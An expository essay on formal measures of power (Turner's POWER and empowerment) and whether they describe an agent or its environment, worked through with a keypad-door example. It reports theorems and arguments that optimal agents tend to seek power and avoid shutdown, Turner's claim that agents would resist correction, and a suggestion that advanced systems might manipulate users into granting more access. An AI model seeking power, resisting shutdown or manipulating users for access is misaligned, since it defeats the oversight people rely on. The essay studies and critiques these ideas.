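# Do formal measures of power describe the environment or the agent?

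## The question and the concepts it needs

A formal measure of power is a formula that assigns a number to how much an agent, such as a person, animal, robot or computer program, can bring about from its position. Artificial intelligence researchers have proposed several since 2005. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER, which takes the best result any behaviour could achieve from a given position for each of many goals, and averages those results. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) surveys a measure of the same name, which expresses in bits how much an agent's actions could influence what it later senses. These measures may describe the position an agent occupies rather than the agent itself, although both sound like descriptions of an agent.

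A door has a keypad with 1,000 possible codes, from 000 to 999, and only one of them opens it. An agent gets one attempt. The right code opens the door permanently, and a wrong code keeps it shut permanently. Two agents with identical hands each face such a door, but one knows the code and the other doesn't. Do they have the same power?

The answer could be yes, because both agents can press the same keys and some sequence of three key presses would open the door for either of them. It could equally be no, because the agent who knows the code gets in at will, while the other fails 999 times in 1,000.

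Logicians distinguish these answers precisely. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) describes a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, with no sign to tell her which is which. A strategy for reaching prosperity exists, because one of the roads goes there, and she knows that it exists. But she does not know which strategy it is, so she does not know how to reach prosperity. In this logic, an agent has know-how only if a single choice works in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. The uninformed agent at the keypad cannot tell apart 1,000 situations, one for each code that might be correct, and no entry works in more than one of them. If the lock also took a master code and the agent knew it, the agent would know how to open the door without learning the ordinary code. Know-how implies that a strategy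 exists, but the reverse does not hold.

In this logic, however, an agent either has know-how or lacks it. An agent who has narrowed the code down to two candidates lacks it, and so does an agent who has ruled out no codes, although the first has an even chance of guessing correctly and the second has one chance in a thousand. Measures of power allow for degrees, and their vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions.

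### States, actions and value

The standard model in that theory is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. A full MDP also has a reward function, and the other three parts make up the environment.

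The keypad door has three states: waiting, open, and shut for good. It has 1,000 actions, one per code. From the waiting state, the correct code leads to "open" with probability 1, and each of the other 999 leads to "shut for good". After that, no action changes the state.

The agents' hands are part of this environment because, by the usual convention, anything an agent cannot change at will is outside the agent, including its muscles or motors. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the correct code is a fact about the transition rule whether or not anybody has learned it.

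A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. With three states and 1,000 actions, the door has 1,000³, or one billion, policies that assign one fixed action to each state. One million of them enter the right code, and these all have the same effect because only the choice in the waiting state matters. The set of policies includes them for both the informed and the uninformed agent.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, and the agent does better the more reward it collects over time. If the goal is to have a door open, the reward could be 1 for each step the door is open and 0 otherwise. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

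The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average from a given state. Entering the correct code earns nothing at the first step, while the door is still closed, and 1 at every step from then on:

0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

An agent that picks a code at random gets this one time in 1,000, so the value of guessing is 9 / 1,000 = 0.009. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy reaches, and an optimal policy is one that reaches it. For the door:

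optimal value = max(9, 0) = 9

where 9 comes from entering the right code and 0 from entering any particular wrong one.

That maximum is taken over every policy, including those the agent would never find. Turner and colleagues take optimal value to capture an agent's ability to achieve a goal. It does so for the agent who knows the code, but it overstates the expected result by a factor of 1,000 for the agent who doesn't. Such a gap can also arise when the agent has all the facts. Someone may know the whole transition rule for a Rubik's cube, meaning exactly how each turn moves the coloured squares, and still be unable to solve it because they can't plan the sequence of turns.

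### Information and channel capacity

Empowerment uses a different branch of mathematics, information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The theory's basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

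Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a woman signals to her neighbour across a valley each evening by leaving a lamp on or off, and the neighbour always sees it correctly. If she decides by tossing a coin, the mutual information between her choice and what the neighbour sees is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she lights the lamp with probability 0.9 each evening, the neighbour can usually predict the signal, and the mutual information drops to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. If she lights it every evening, the mutual information is zero.

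Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of sending could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The lamp's capacity in clear air is 1 bit, however the woman behaves. If fog makes the neighbour misread the lamp one evening in ten, in either direction, the capacity falls to about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Capacity therefore depends on the lamp and the weather, while mutual information also depends on the sender's habits. Capacity is useful to engineers because whoever lays a telegraph cable does not know what the customers will send. Salge and colleagues apply capacity to an agent by treating the agent's actions as the sender and its later sensor readings as the receiver.

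### Affordance and capability

The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for the ways in which things lend themselves to being acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives as examples the edibility of an apple and the walkability of a trail. An affordance, in the sense that matters for measures of power, is something a situation makes possible for an agent with a given body and access, whether or not the agent can find or carry out the steps. The keypad door affords opening to both agents. (Whether affordances belong to the environment alone or to a relation between environment and body is a further question, which two agents with the same hands leave untouched.)

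A capability is what an agent's own knowledge, learning and planning let it achieve with the actions it has. Only the agent who knows the code has the capability to open the door.

Philosophers have drawn related distinctions about ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, racquet in hand, has both the general and the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she keeps the general ability but loses the specific one. Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability applies to the lucky guesser. Like someone who rolls a six with a fair die, the guesser had the simple ability to succeed but no control over the result.

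*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a philosophical account of capability in machine-learning models, on which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes success by guessing. Whether a system has a capability can still depend on how X is described. Suppose a door's code is 417 and an agent doesn't know this. If it tried to enter 417, it would reliably succeed, but if it tried to open the door, it would reliably fail, although both require the same three key presses. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) also distinguishes generic claims, such as "Jian can hit a homerun", from claims about a specific time, such as "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch". Typical claims about AI, such as that GPT-4 can pass the bar exam,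 are generic. A measure of power takes a particular state as its input, so it is closer to a specific claim.

The usage now common in AI governance comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in November 2023. They divide the ground as follows:

- Available affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has at its disposal, such as internet access.
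- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours that the system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit right now, with its present affordances in its present surroundings. The stored chatbot has no contextual capability to chat until someone loads it.
- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it is. Their example, from 2023, is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator.

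They distinguish propensities, meaning what a system tends to do out of all it could do, from capabilities. An agent who knows the code to a door but has no keypad within reach has the absolute capability to open it but lacks the contextual capability.

Sharkey and colleagues call affordances and absolute capabilities "orthogonal". Connecting a system to the internet expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Training a language model offline on a fixed body of text can greatly increase its absolute capabilities, even though the model can only predict that text during training.

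Capability and affordances do not separate cleanly. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" seems to include a slip of paper with the code on it, which would make the uninformed agent absolutely capable of opening the door too. Fixing the available actions and information removes that difficulty, but we still have to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's standing instructions, and the databases from which it retrieves text, as parts of the system. A code written into the instructions would then contribute to capability, while the same code in a file on someone else's server would be an affordance.

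Later authors differ on what counts as a capability and what counts as an affordance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts the 2023 definition and lists permission to run code as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes executing code as a capability and uses "affordances" only for the system's components and design. The label on a quantity is therefore poor evidence of what the quantity depends on.

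### Swapping the agent, changing the environment

A more dependable method is to vary the agent and the environment separately. The first test is to swap the agent for a better or worse planner, keeping the states, actions and transition rule fixed, and see whether the number changes. The second is to keep the agent and change the environment, for instance by cutting the wires behind the keypad so that no code works. The table applies both tests to the two values worked out for the door and to a crude measure of knowledge.

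| Quantity | Agent knows the code | Swap: agent guesses | Same informed agent, wires cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Value of the agent's own policy | 9 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Wrong codes the agent can rule out | 999 | 0 | 999 |

Optimal value changes when the wires are cut but not with the swap, so it describes the environment. The count of excluded codes changes only with the swap, so it describes the agent. The value of the agent's own policy changes in both cases. Cutting the wires reduces this value and optimal value to zero, and only the swap distinguishes them, so changing the environment is weak evidence when used alone.

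The swap must change only the agent. Giving the replacement longer arms or permission to try twice would also change the environment. How much a swap matters can also depend on the environment. If the lock allowed unlimited attempts, an uninformed agent could count up from 000 and would be certain to get in eventually, provided that the state records its progress. Raising γ would then narrow the relative gap between the informed and uninformed agents without changing what either knows. With every code equally likely to be correct, counting is worth about 0.09 at γ = 0.9, a hundredth of what the informed agent gets. At γ = 0.999, where delay reduces the value of rewards much less, counting is worth about 632, compared with 999 for the informed agent.

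The right response to a dangerous score depends on whether it reflects the agent's situation or the agent itself. If it reflects the situation, a much weaker system in the same place would get the same score, and the sensible response is to change the situation by cutting off internet access, narrowing permissions or releasing the system in stages. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every proposal to widen a system's affordances, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* favours limits on affordances partly because developers can act on them today. If the score reflects the agent, those limits help only while they hold, and the score is a reason for caution about the model wherever it runs, including about training it further and about who can copy it. People who confuse the two could be reassured by a low score from a model tested with little access, even though it would do a great deal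 with more, or could judge a model dangerous because it was given many tools that it can't use. The strength of a restriction on access may also depend partly on how capable the restricted system is, since the *Playbook* raises the possibility that advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances.

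## POWER: average optimal value over many goals

The optimal value of 9 at the keypad was for a single goal, having the door open. POWER averages optimal value over many goals. The idea came from a puzzle in Alexander Turner's earlier work on accidental damage by machines. He had given an agent a task and penalised it for changing how well it could pursue other, randomly generated goals. The penalty kept the agent from wrecking things people might want intact, even though the random goals contained no information about what people want. Turner told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that at first he had only an intuitive explanation, which was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies can do nothing, and a faster one does many things better. He wrote the paper on POWER to find out what in the structure of the world causes this.

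Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with many goals, and a person in restraints has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. They formalize this view by representing the range of goals as a probability distribution D over reward functions.

### The definition

For a state s and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

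POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, R(s) is the reward in the agent's current state, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent has already collected it and cannot change it by acting. A measure of control over the future should not go up just because the current state's reward is high.

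The factor (1 − γ) / γ keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, the weights on all steps after the current one (0.9 + 0.81 + …) add up to 9, and multiplying by the factor, 1/9, brings the total to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step, starting with the next step, and it lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do. Having the door open was worth 9 to the informed agent at γ = 0.9 and 999 at γ = 0.999, but after rescaling it is worth 1 at both discount rates.

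The formula optimizes the policy for each reward function before averaging over reward functions, and this order matters. If one policy had to be used for every goal, and each state's reward were drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every policy would score 1/2 from every state, because any weighted average of such draws has an expected value of 1/2. A state scores above 1/2 only because the policy can change with the goal, and the formula always uses the best policy that exists for each goal.

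### Three worked values

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with the same uniform rewards. One draw averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of n averages n/(n + 1).

Their simplest case is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. If its reward is R, the agent collects R at every step whatever it does, so the weighted average is R and POWER is the mean of one draw:

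POWER = 1/2

Next, take a room where the agent can stay as long as it likes, with a door to a side room where it cannot stay. Each visit to the side room lasts one step, and then the agent has to come back. Let a be the reward in the main room and b the reward in the side room. Staying put earns a per step. Alternating between the rooms earns b, a, b, a and so on, and the discounted average of that sequence is (b + γa) / (1 + γ). Alternating is better exactly when b is greater than a, so in every case the best the agent can do is

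(max(a, b) + γa) / (1 + γ)

The larger of two draws averages 2/3 and a alone averages 1/2, which gives

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This is about 0.65 at γ = 0.1 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The side room is worth less to a patient agent because the agent can only be there every other step, which matters less when most of the weight is on the first move.

If the agent can also stay in the other room, it picks the better room and stays there, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

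### The keypad

An agent at the keypad faces two lasting outcomes, open and shut for good. The best policy for each goal gets the larger of their two rewards at every later step, so with uniform rewards

POWER(waiting) = E[max(R(open), R(shut))] = 2/3

POWER doesn't depend on how many codes lead to each outcome. If the numbers were reversed, so that 999 codes opened the door and one jammed it, POWER would still be 2/3, because an optimal agent needs only one code that leads to the outcome it prefers.

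POWER stays at 2/3 when the guesser replaces the informed agent, because the formula maximises over policies that include entering the right code. Cutting the wires behind the keypad lowers POWER to 1/2, the same as for a terminal state, because every code now leaves the door shut. POWER thus responds to both tests in the same way as the optimal value for a single goal, and averaging over many goals does not make it depend on what the agent knows.

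The definition has four inputs: the state, the environment with its transition rule, the discount rate and the distribution of rewards. None of them records what the agent believes, how far ahead it can search or how it gets from a goal to an action. (In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a bounded-agent POWER that replaces the maximum with the policies a particular agent would produce.)

POWER can still depend on the agent through the discount rate, if γ stands for the agent's patience. Suppose a traveller can either settle for good in one town, or walk on to a village where nobody can stay and from there settle in either of two other towns. With uniform rewards and γ near 0, she cares only about her next stop, a choice between a town and the village, and her POWER is close to 2/3. With γ near 1, she cares almost entirely about which of the three towns she settles in, and her POWER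 is close to 3/4. The reward distribution can also depend on the agent, because Turner and colleagues let it stand for an observer's beliefs about what the agent wants. But patience and wants are both matters of preference, so two agents who share them and differ only in skill have the same POWER.

### How much the reward distribution matters

The uniform distribution over rewards is one choice, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking of states by POWER. The table gives POWER for the three states of the keypad door under the uniform distribution and under two distributions that each contain a single goal.

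| State | Independent uniform rewards | Reward 1 only when open | Reward 1 only when shut for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Open | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shut for good | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

If the only goal is to have the door jammed, the state in which it is permanently jammed has a POWER of 1. No state can score higher, since POWER never exceeds the highest reward available anywhere in the environment, averaged over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that their own terminal state likewise has maximal POWER when the distribution puts all its weight on rewarding that state. An agent there can do nothing, yet it gets the highest possible reward under that distribution.

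Less extreme distributions also change POWER. Suppose goals reward an open door by anywhere from 0 to 1, but a jammed one by at most 0.5. POWER in the waiting state falls from 2/3 to 13/24, or about 0.54, while the open door stays at 0.5, so having the choice adds 1/24 instead of 1/6. If every goal rewarded both outcomes equally, the choice would add nothing. POWER therefore measures how much better an agent can do by having options, not how many it has, and that depends on how differently the goals under consideration reward those options.

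Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines whether positions can be ranked by power without information about an agent's goals. He uses decision trees with arbitrary utilities for final outcomes, so he doesn't have to assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time. He gives several definitions of power and argues that, to different degrees, each identifies something useful for most final goals. He also proves that no such notion ranks every pair of options. In many situations, the options can't be ranked without substantive information about the agent's goals, although he thinks predictions improve for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Like POWER, his framework assumes optimal choices, since the utility of reaching a point in the tree is the most the agent could expect by choosing optimally from there.

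### The power-seeking theorems

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, so Turner and colleagues ask which positions have more POWER under most distributions. They find conditions under which the layout of the environment determines the answer.

The paper's running example has eight states. An agent at a junction can shut down for good, go left or go right. Each side has an entrance and two rooms, and there is no way back to the junction. On the right, the agent can move between the rooms and stay in either. The left side is the same except that the agent can stay in only one of its rooms, as in the calculation above. If we relabel each left-hand state as its right-hand counterpart, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it can do on the right. In the paper's terms, the right side contains a copy of the left. The reverse is not true, because the right side has a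 second room where the agent can stay.

A goal that gives a reward of 1 in both left-hand rooms and 0 elsewhere favours the left. An agent in a left-hand room can earn 1/(1 − γ) in total, while an agent in a right-hand room earns nothing. Swapping the rewards of the two sides reverses this. The same swap turns every goal, or distribution over goals, that favours the left into one that favours the right, and it never turns two different ones into the same one. So, among the at most 8! = 40,320 ways to assign a given set of rewards to the eight states, at least as many give the right more POWER as give the left more.

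"Most" in these theorems is weaker than the everyday word, because a tie is enough. If a goal rewards only one of the eight states, going right is better for three placements of the reward, going left is better for three, and neither is better for the remaining two (the junction itself and shutdown). For other goals, more reassignments of the rewards favour going right than going left, and no goal has more that favour going left.

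Under similar conditions, the action that leads to the side with more options is also optimal for most reward functions. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. Because more options give more POWER, optimal policies therefore tend to seek power.

Exact copies are rare outside simple examples, and Turner and colleagues call the symmetry conditions hard to satisfy. Their results apply more widely when the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Rewards along the way then hardly matter, so it is enough to compare the final states or cycles the agent could end up in. If an agent could stay permanently in any of eleven states, one of them shutdown, and the states' rewards were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown would be the best final state for one goal in eleven. In Pac-Man,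 a player who runs into a ghost stays in a "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other final states. Avoiding immediate death is therefore better for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

These long-run results apply only to where an agent ends up, so it can pass through almost any state on the way. A robot crossing a room tends not to idle forever in one particular spot, but it may well stop there for a while. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so a policy that tends to end up elsewhere has to avoid it altogether.

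The conclusions also depend on the agent playing optimally, as a small extension of the keypad example shows. Suppose an agent can either step up to the keypad or walk into a closet that locks behind it permanently. There are three lasting outcomes (open, jammed and closet), and with uniform rewards and γ close to 1, each is best for a third of goals. An agent who knows the code should therefore choose the keypad for the two thirds of goals where the closet isn't best. An agent who has to guess will jam the door 999 times in 1,000. For that agent, by symmetry, the keypad is the better choice for exactly half of goals. Both agents have the same extra option in the environment, but only the one who knows the code should choose the keypad for most goals.

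### More POWER without being optimal

Optimal policies do not always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal value. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which an agent can go north or north-east. Every lasting outcome available by the north-east route is also available by the north route, which offers one more. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4 and the state to the north-east has 2/3. But going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

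The paper explains the gap by comparing POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to something like a median. Suppose an action leads to values of 10, 4 and 4 for three equally likely goals, and its alternative leads to 5 for each of them. The first action has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the alternative is better for two of the three goals. So even perfectly rational agents won't necessarily head for a high-scoring state most of the time. To predict that they will, we need one of the theorems, and the environment must meet its conditions.

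### From optimal policies to actual agents

Turner and colleagues write that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, because many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent and learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over, because the field works to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says the theorems do not prove that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems must seek power. It considers them relevant because they show that behaviour people would describe as power-seeking can be optimal for an agent that does not value power for its own sake.

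The most sustained criticism comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that something may help an agent achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents may be likely to pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that AI threatens humanity needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently. POWER can't establish that claim, because an agent can have a lot of POWER, and want more, in order to save whales or benefit humanity.

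Thorstad's deepest objection is to the reassignment of rewards. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two left-hand rooms at 2, the two right-hand rooms at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand rooms, it will go right instead, and most reassignments lead it away from shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has. The reassigned values affect what it does only if it could easily have ended up with them. That depends on how people design and train such agents, which the model leaves out. Thorstad uses himself as a parallel example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do greatly increases the number of reassignments under which he commits a crime, but barely changes the chance that he will commit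 one.

This objection seems right against any direct step from "most reward functions" to "most agents that people will build". Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't favour harmful power-seeking. Thorstad relies on the expectation that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training would still reliably prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about training, and the theorems support it no more than its opposite.

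Thorstad also tests POWER with a thought experiment in which "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move from any state in it to any other. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both sides of the map, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it gives up the counting that the case for shutdown avoidance depends on.

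Suppose Dreamland has 99 states and the agent can also stay in any of them. With independent uniform rewards, each dream state has a POWER of 99/100, well above the 2/3 of a right-hand room, although the agent can do nothing there that affects anyone. If every goal gave all the dream states the same reward, their POWER would be 1/2, the same as that of the single shutdown state. The score therefore depends on whether the modeller lets goals reward the 99 dream states separately. This is one case of the more general effect of splitting states.

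In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) went further than the paper had, concluding that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent would very probably resist correction. The same year, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward. They consider decision procedures that range from optimal through learned to random, and find that the tendency to seek power comes from a procedure being retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting such as the reward function redirects it towards different outcomes. The theorems therefore no longer require perfect planning, though POWER as defined above still takes its maximum over all policies.

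Turner later argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this argument as a general caution against inferring how trained policies behave from how optimal ones do. During training, reward determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens and by how much. The resulting system may have picked up other aims, or nothing much like an aim, so a theorem about the best policy for most reward functions need not describe what training on those reward functions would produce. Turner still stands by the mathematics, but he now considers optimal policies a misleading frame for thinking about AI alignment.

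## Empowerment: channel capacity from actions to later states

Empowerment can be computed without specifying any goals, whereas POWER requires choosing which goals to average over. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it as an alternative to utility functions that engineers must design for each task. They wanted one quantity that could stand in for the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, all of which give the bacterium, chimpanzee or person more options. They also had a precedent in the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players paid attention to "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

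Counting moves isn't always enough, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory. They took their view of the agent from Gibson's account of affordances, so empowerment was closer to affordance than to capability from the start.

### The definition

An agent in state s performs n actions in a row, written Aⁿ, and then reads its sensors, written S. Its n-step empowerment is

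Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S | s)

The mutual information is how much the final sensor reading reveals about which sequence of actions the agent performed. Its maximum over all probability distributions on those sequences is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors.

The link from actions to readings has to be causal. Someone who carries an umbrella on rainy days will often see wet pavement when she has it, but carrying it does not wet the pavement. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by what happens when someone sets the actions from outside, regardless of what the agent would normally have done. If we chose at random the days on which she carried her umbrella, we could not infer our choice from the state of the pavement.

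In a deterministic world the formula becomes very simple. Mutual information is H(S) − H(S|Aⁿ), and the second term is zero because each sequence leads to exactly one reading. That leaves the entropy of the reading, which is largest when all k reachable readings are equally likely:

Eₙ(s) = log₂ k

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. The agent senses its own position, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stay where it is. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but these end in only 61 different cells, so the agent's 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

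### The keypad, and what the maximum does

The keypad offers 1,000 actions but only two outcomes that the agent can tell apart, so empowerment in the waiting state is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues discuss cases like this, where many action sequences produce only two outcomes and the agent may as well treat them as two "meta-actions". The channel reaches this capacity when the agent enters the right code half the time and any mix of wrong codes the other half.

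Neither agent chooses codes in the way that achieves the maximum. An informed agent who wants to get in always enters the same code, so the mutual information is zero, and a guesser who picks codes uniformly produces about 0.011 bits. Empowerment is still 1 bit for both, because the maximum is taken over all distributions of actions, whether or not the agent could carry them out. Cutting the wires reduces it to zero for both. Like POWER, empowerment depends on the wires and not on which of the two agents is acting.

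Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution that achieves capacity is only used to score a state. Even an agent maximising its empowerment doesn't follow it. Such an agent scores each state it could move to and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose the agent at the keypad can also leave the keys alone. Three outcomes are then possible after one step, and the scoring distribution gives each a probability of one third, so an agent that followed it would enter a code two thirds of the time. But the agent has zero empowerment once the door is open or jammed, so an agent that seeks empowerment would never enter a code.

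If the world is noisy, the best distribution over actions has to allow for that. Suppose the latch sticks one time in ten after the right code, and the door then stays shut for good. Capacity falls to 0.76 bits, which is achieved by entering the right code about 46% of the time. For larger problems, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It typically starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average result, until the score settles. It needs the probability of each outcome given each action, but no information about how the agent chooses.

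### The agent's sensors and actuators

Empowerment depends on the agent's body. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by putting a box on their grid and varying whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position. The table gives the range, in bits, of 5-step empowerment over the agent's possible starting cells.

| | Box fixed in place | Box can be pushed |
|---|---|---|
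| Agent can't sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box blocks some moves, so empowerment is slightly lower near it. Whether the agent can sense the box makes no difference, because its position never changes. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby, because walks that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, empowerment is the same as if there were no box. Pushing the box changes the world just as much, but the agent's sensors don't register the change.

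This requirement separates empowerment from POWER. If we blindfold and deafen both agents at the keypad so that neither can tell whether the door has opened, their empowerment is zero, even though the right code still works. Their POWER is still 2/3, because rewards attach to states whether or not the agent senses them. Klyubin and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives the result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

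They also ran an evolutionary search for sensors that maximize an agent's empowerment at various distances from a signal source. Each sensor compared the signal at up to 20 nearby points and reported which was strongest. At the source, the best sensor gave the agent 4.32 bits, which is log₂ 20, the maximum for such a sensor. For an agent starting 20 cells away both horizontally and vertically, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. Replacing an agent with one that has better sensors or longer legs can therefore change the score. This replacement changes the body, which the swap described earlier keeps fixed. Affordances also depend on the body.

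*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's sensor as a matrix that picks out the parts of the future state the agent is to control. Shah and colleagues reason that an agent need not care about the whole state. They simulated a flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment with a sensor for its own heading only. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, simulated agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive, aligned flock. Shah and colleagues link the contrast to the choice of sensor, although the two models also differ in other ways.

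If the modeller chooses the sensor, empowerment is less independent of goals than it appears, because restricting the sensor to the agent's heading or location determines in advance which differences between futures count. In POWER, the reward distribution determines which differences count.

### Actual and estimated empowerment

Everything so far concerns actual empowerment, which an outside observer with a correct model of the world could calculate. An agent that calculates its own empowerment has to use its own model, and Salge and colleagues note that errors in the model can skew the result. The agent's knowledge therefore affects its estimate of its empowerment, but not the actual value.

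*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) illustrates this with an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. If the agent knows its coordinates, its four moves lead to four predictable positions, and it calculates its empowerment as 2 bits. If it doesn't know where it is, it can't predict what its position sensor will read after any move, and it calculates its empowerment as zero.

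The same reasoning applies to the keypad. The guesser gives every code the same one-in-a-thousand chance of opening the door, so its choice of code makes no difference to what it expects to see, and its estimated empowerment is zero. An agent that has narrowed the code down to two candidates gives each of them an even chance of opening the door and every other code no chance. Its estimated empowerment is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

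| Agent at the keypad | Actual empowerment | Agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Has two candidates left | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| Has no idea | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Is certain of a wrong code | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Knows the code, but not that the wires are cut | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first three rows look like a scale of capability. They fit a general rule that Salge and colleagues report: on average, knowing more about the current state of the world can raise empowerment but not lower it. This rule assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. In the last two rows, an agent that is certain of a wrong code and an agent that has not noticed the cut wires both estimate a full bit, but neither can open the door. Estimated empowerment therefore describes how much control an agent believes it has, which matches its capability only if its beliefs are accurate.

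An agent can also underrate the control it would have in a region it has barely explored, because it may mistake its own ignorance for noise. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent would do better in the long run to explore the region and correct its model.

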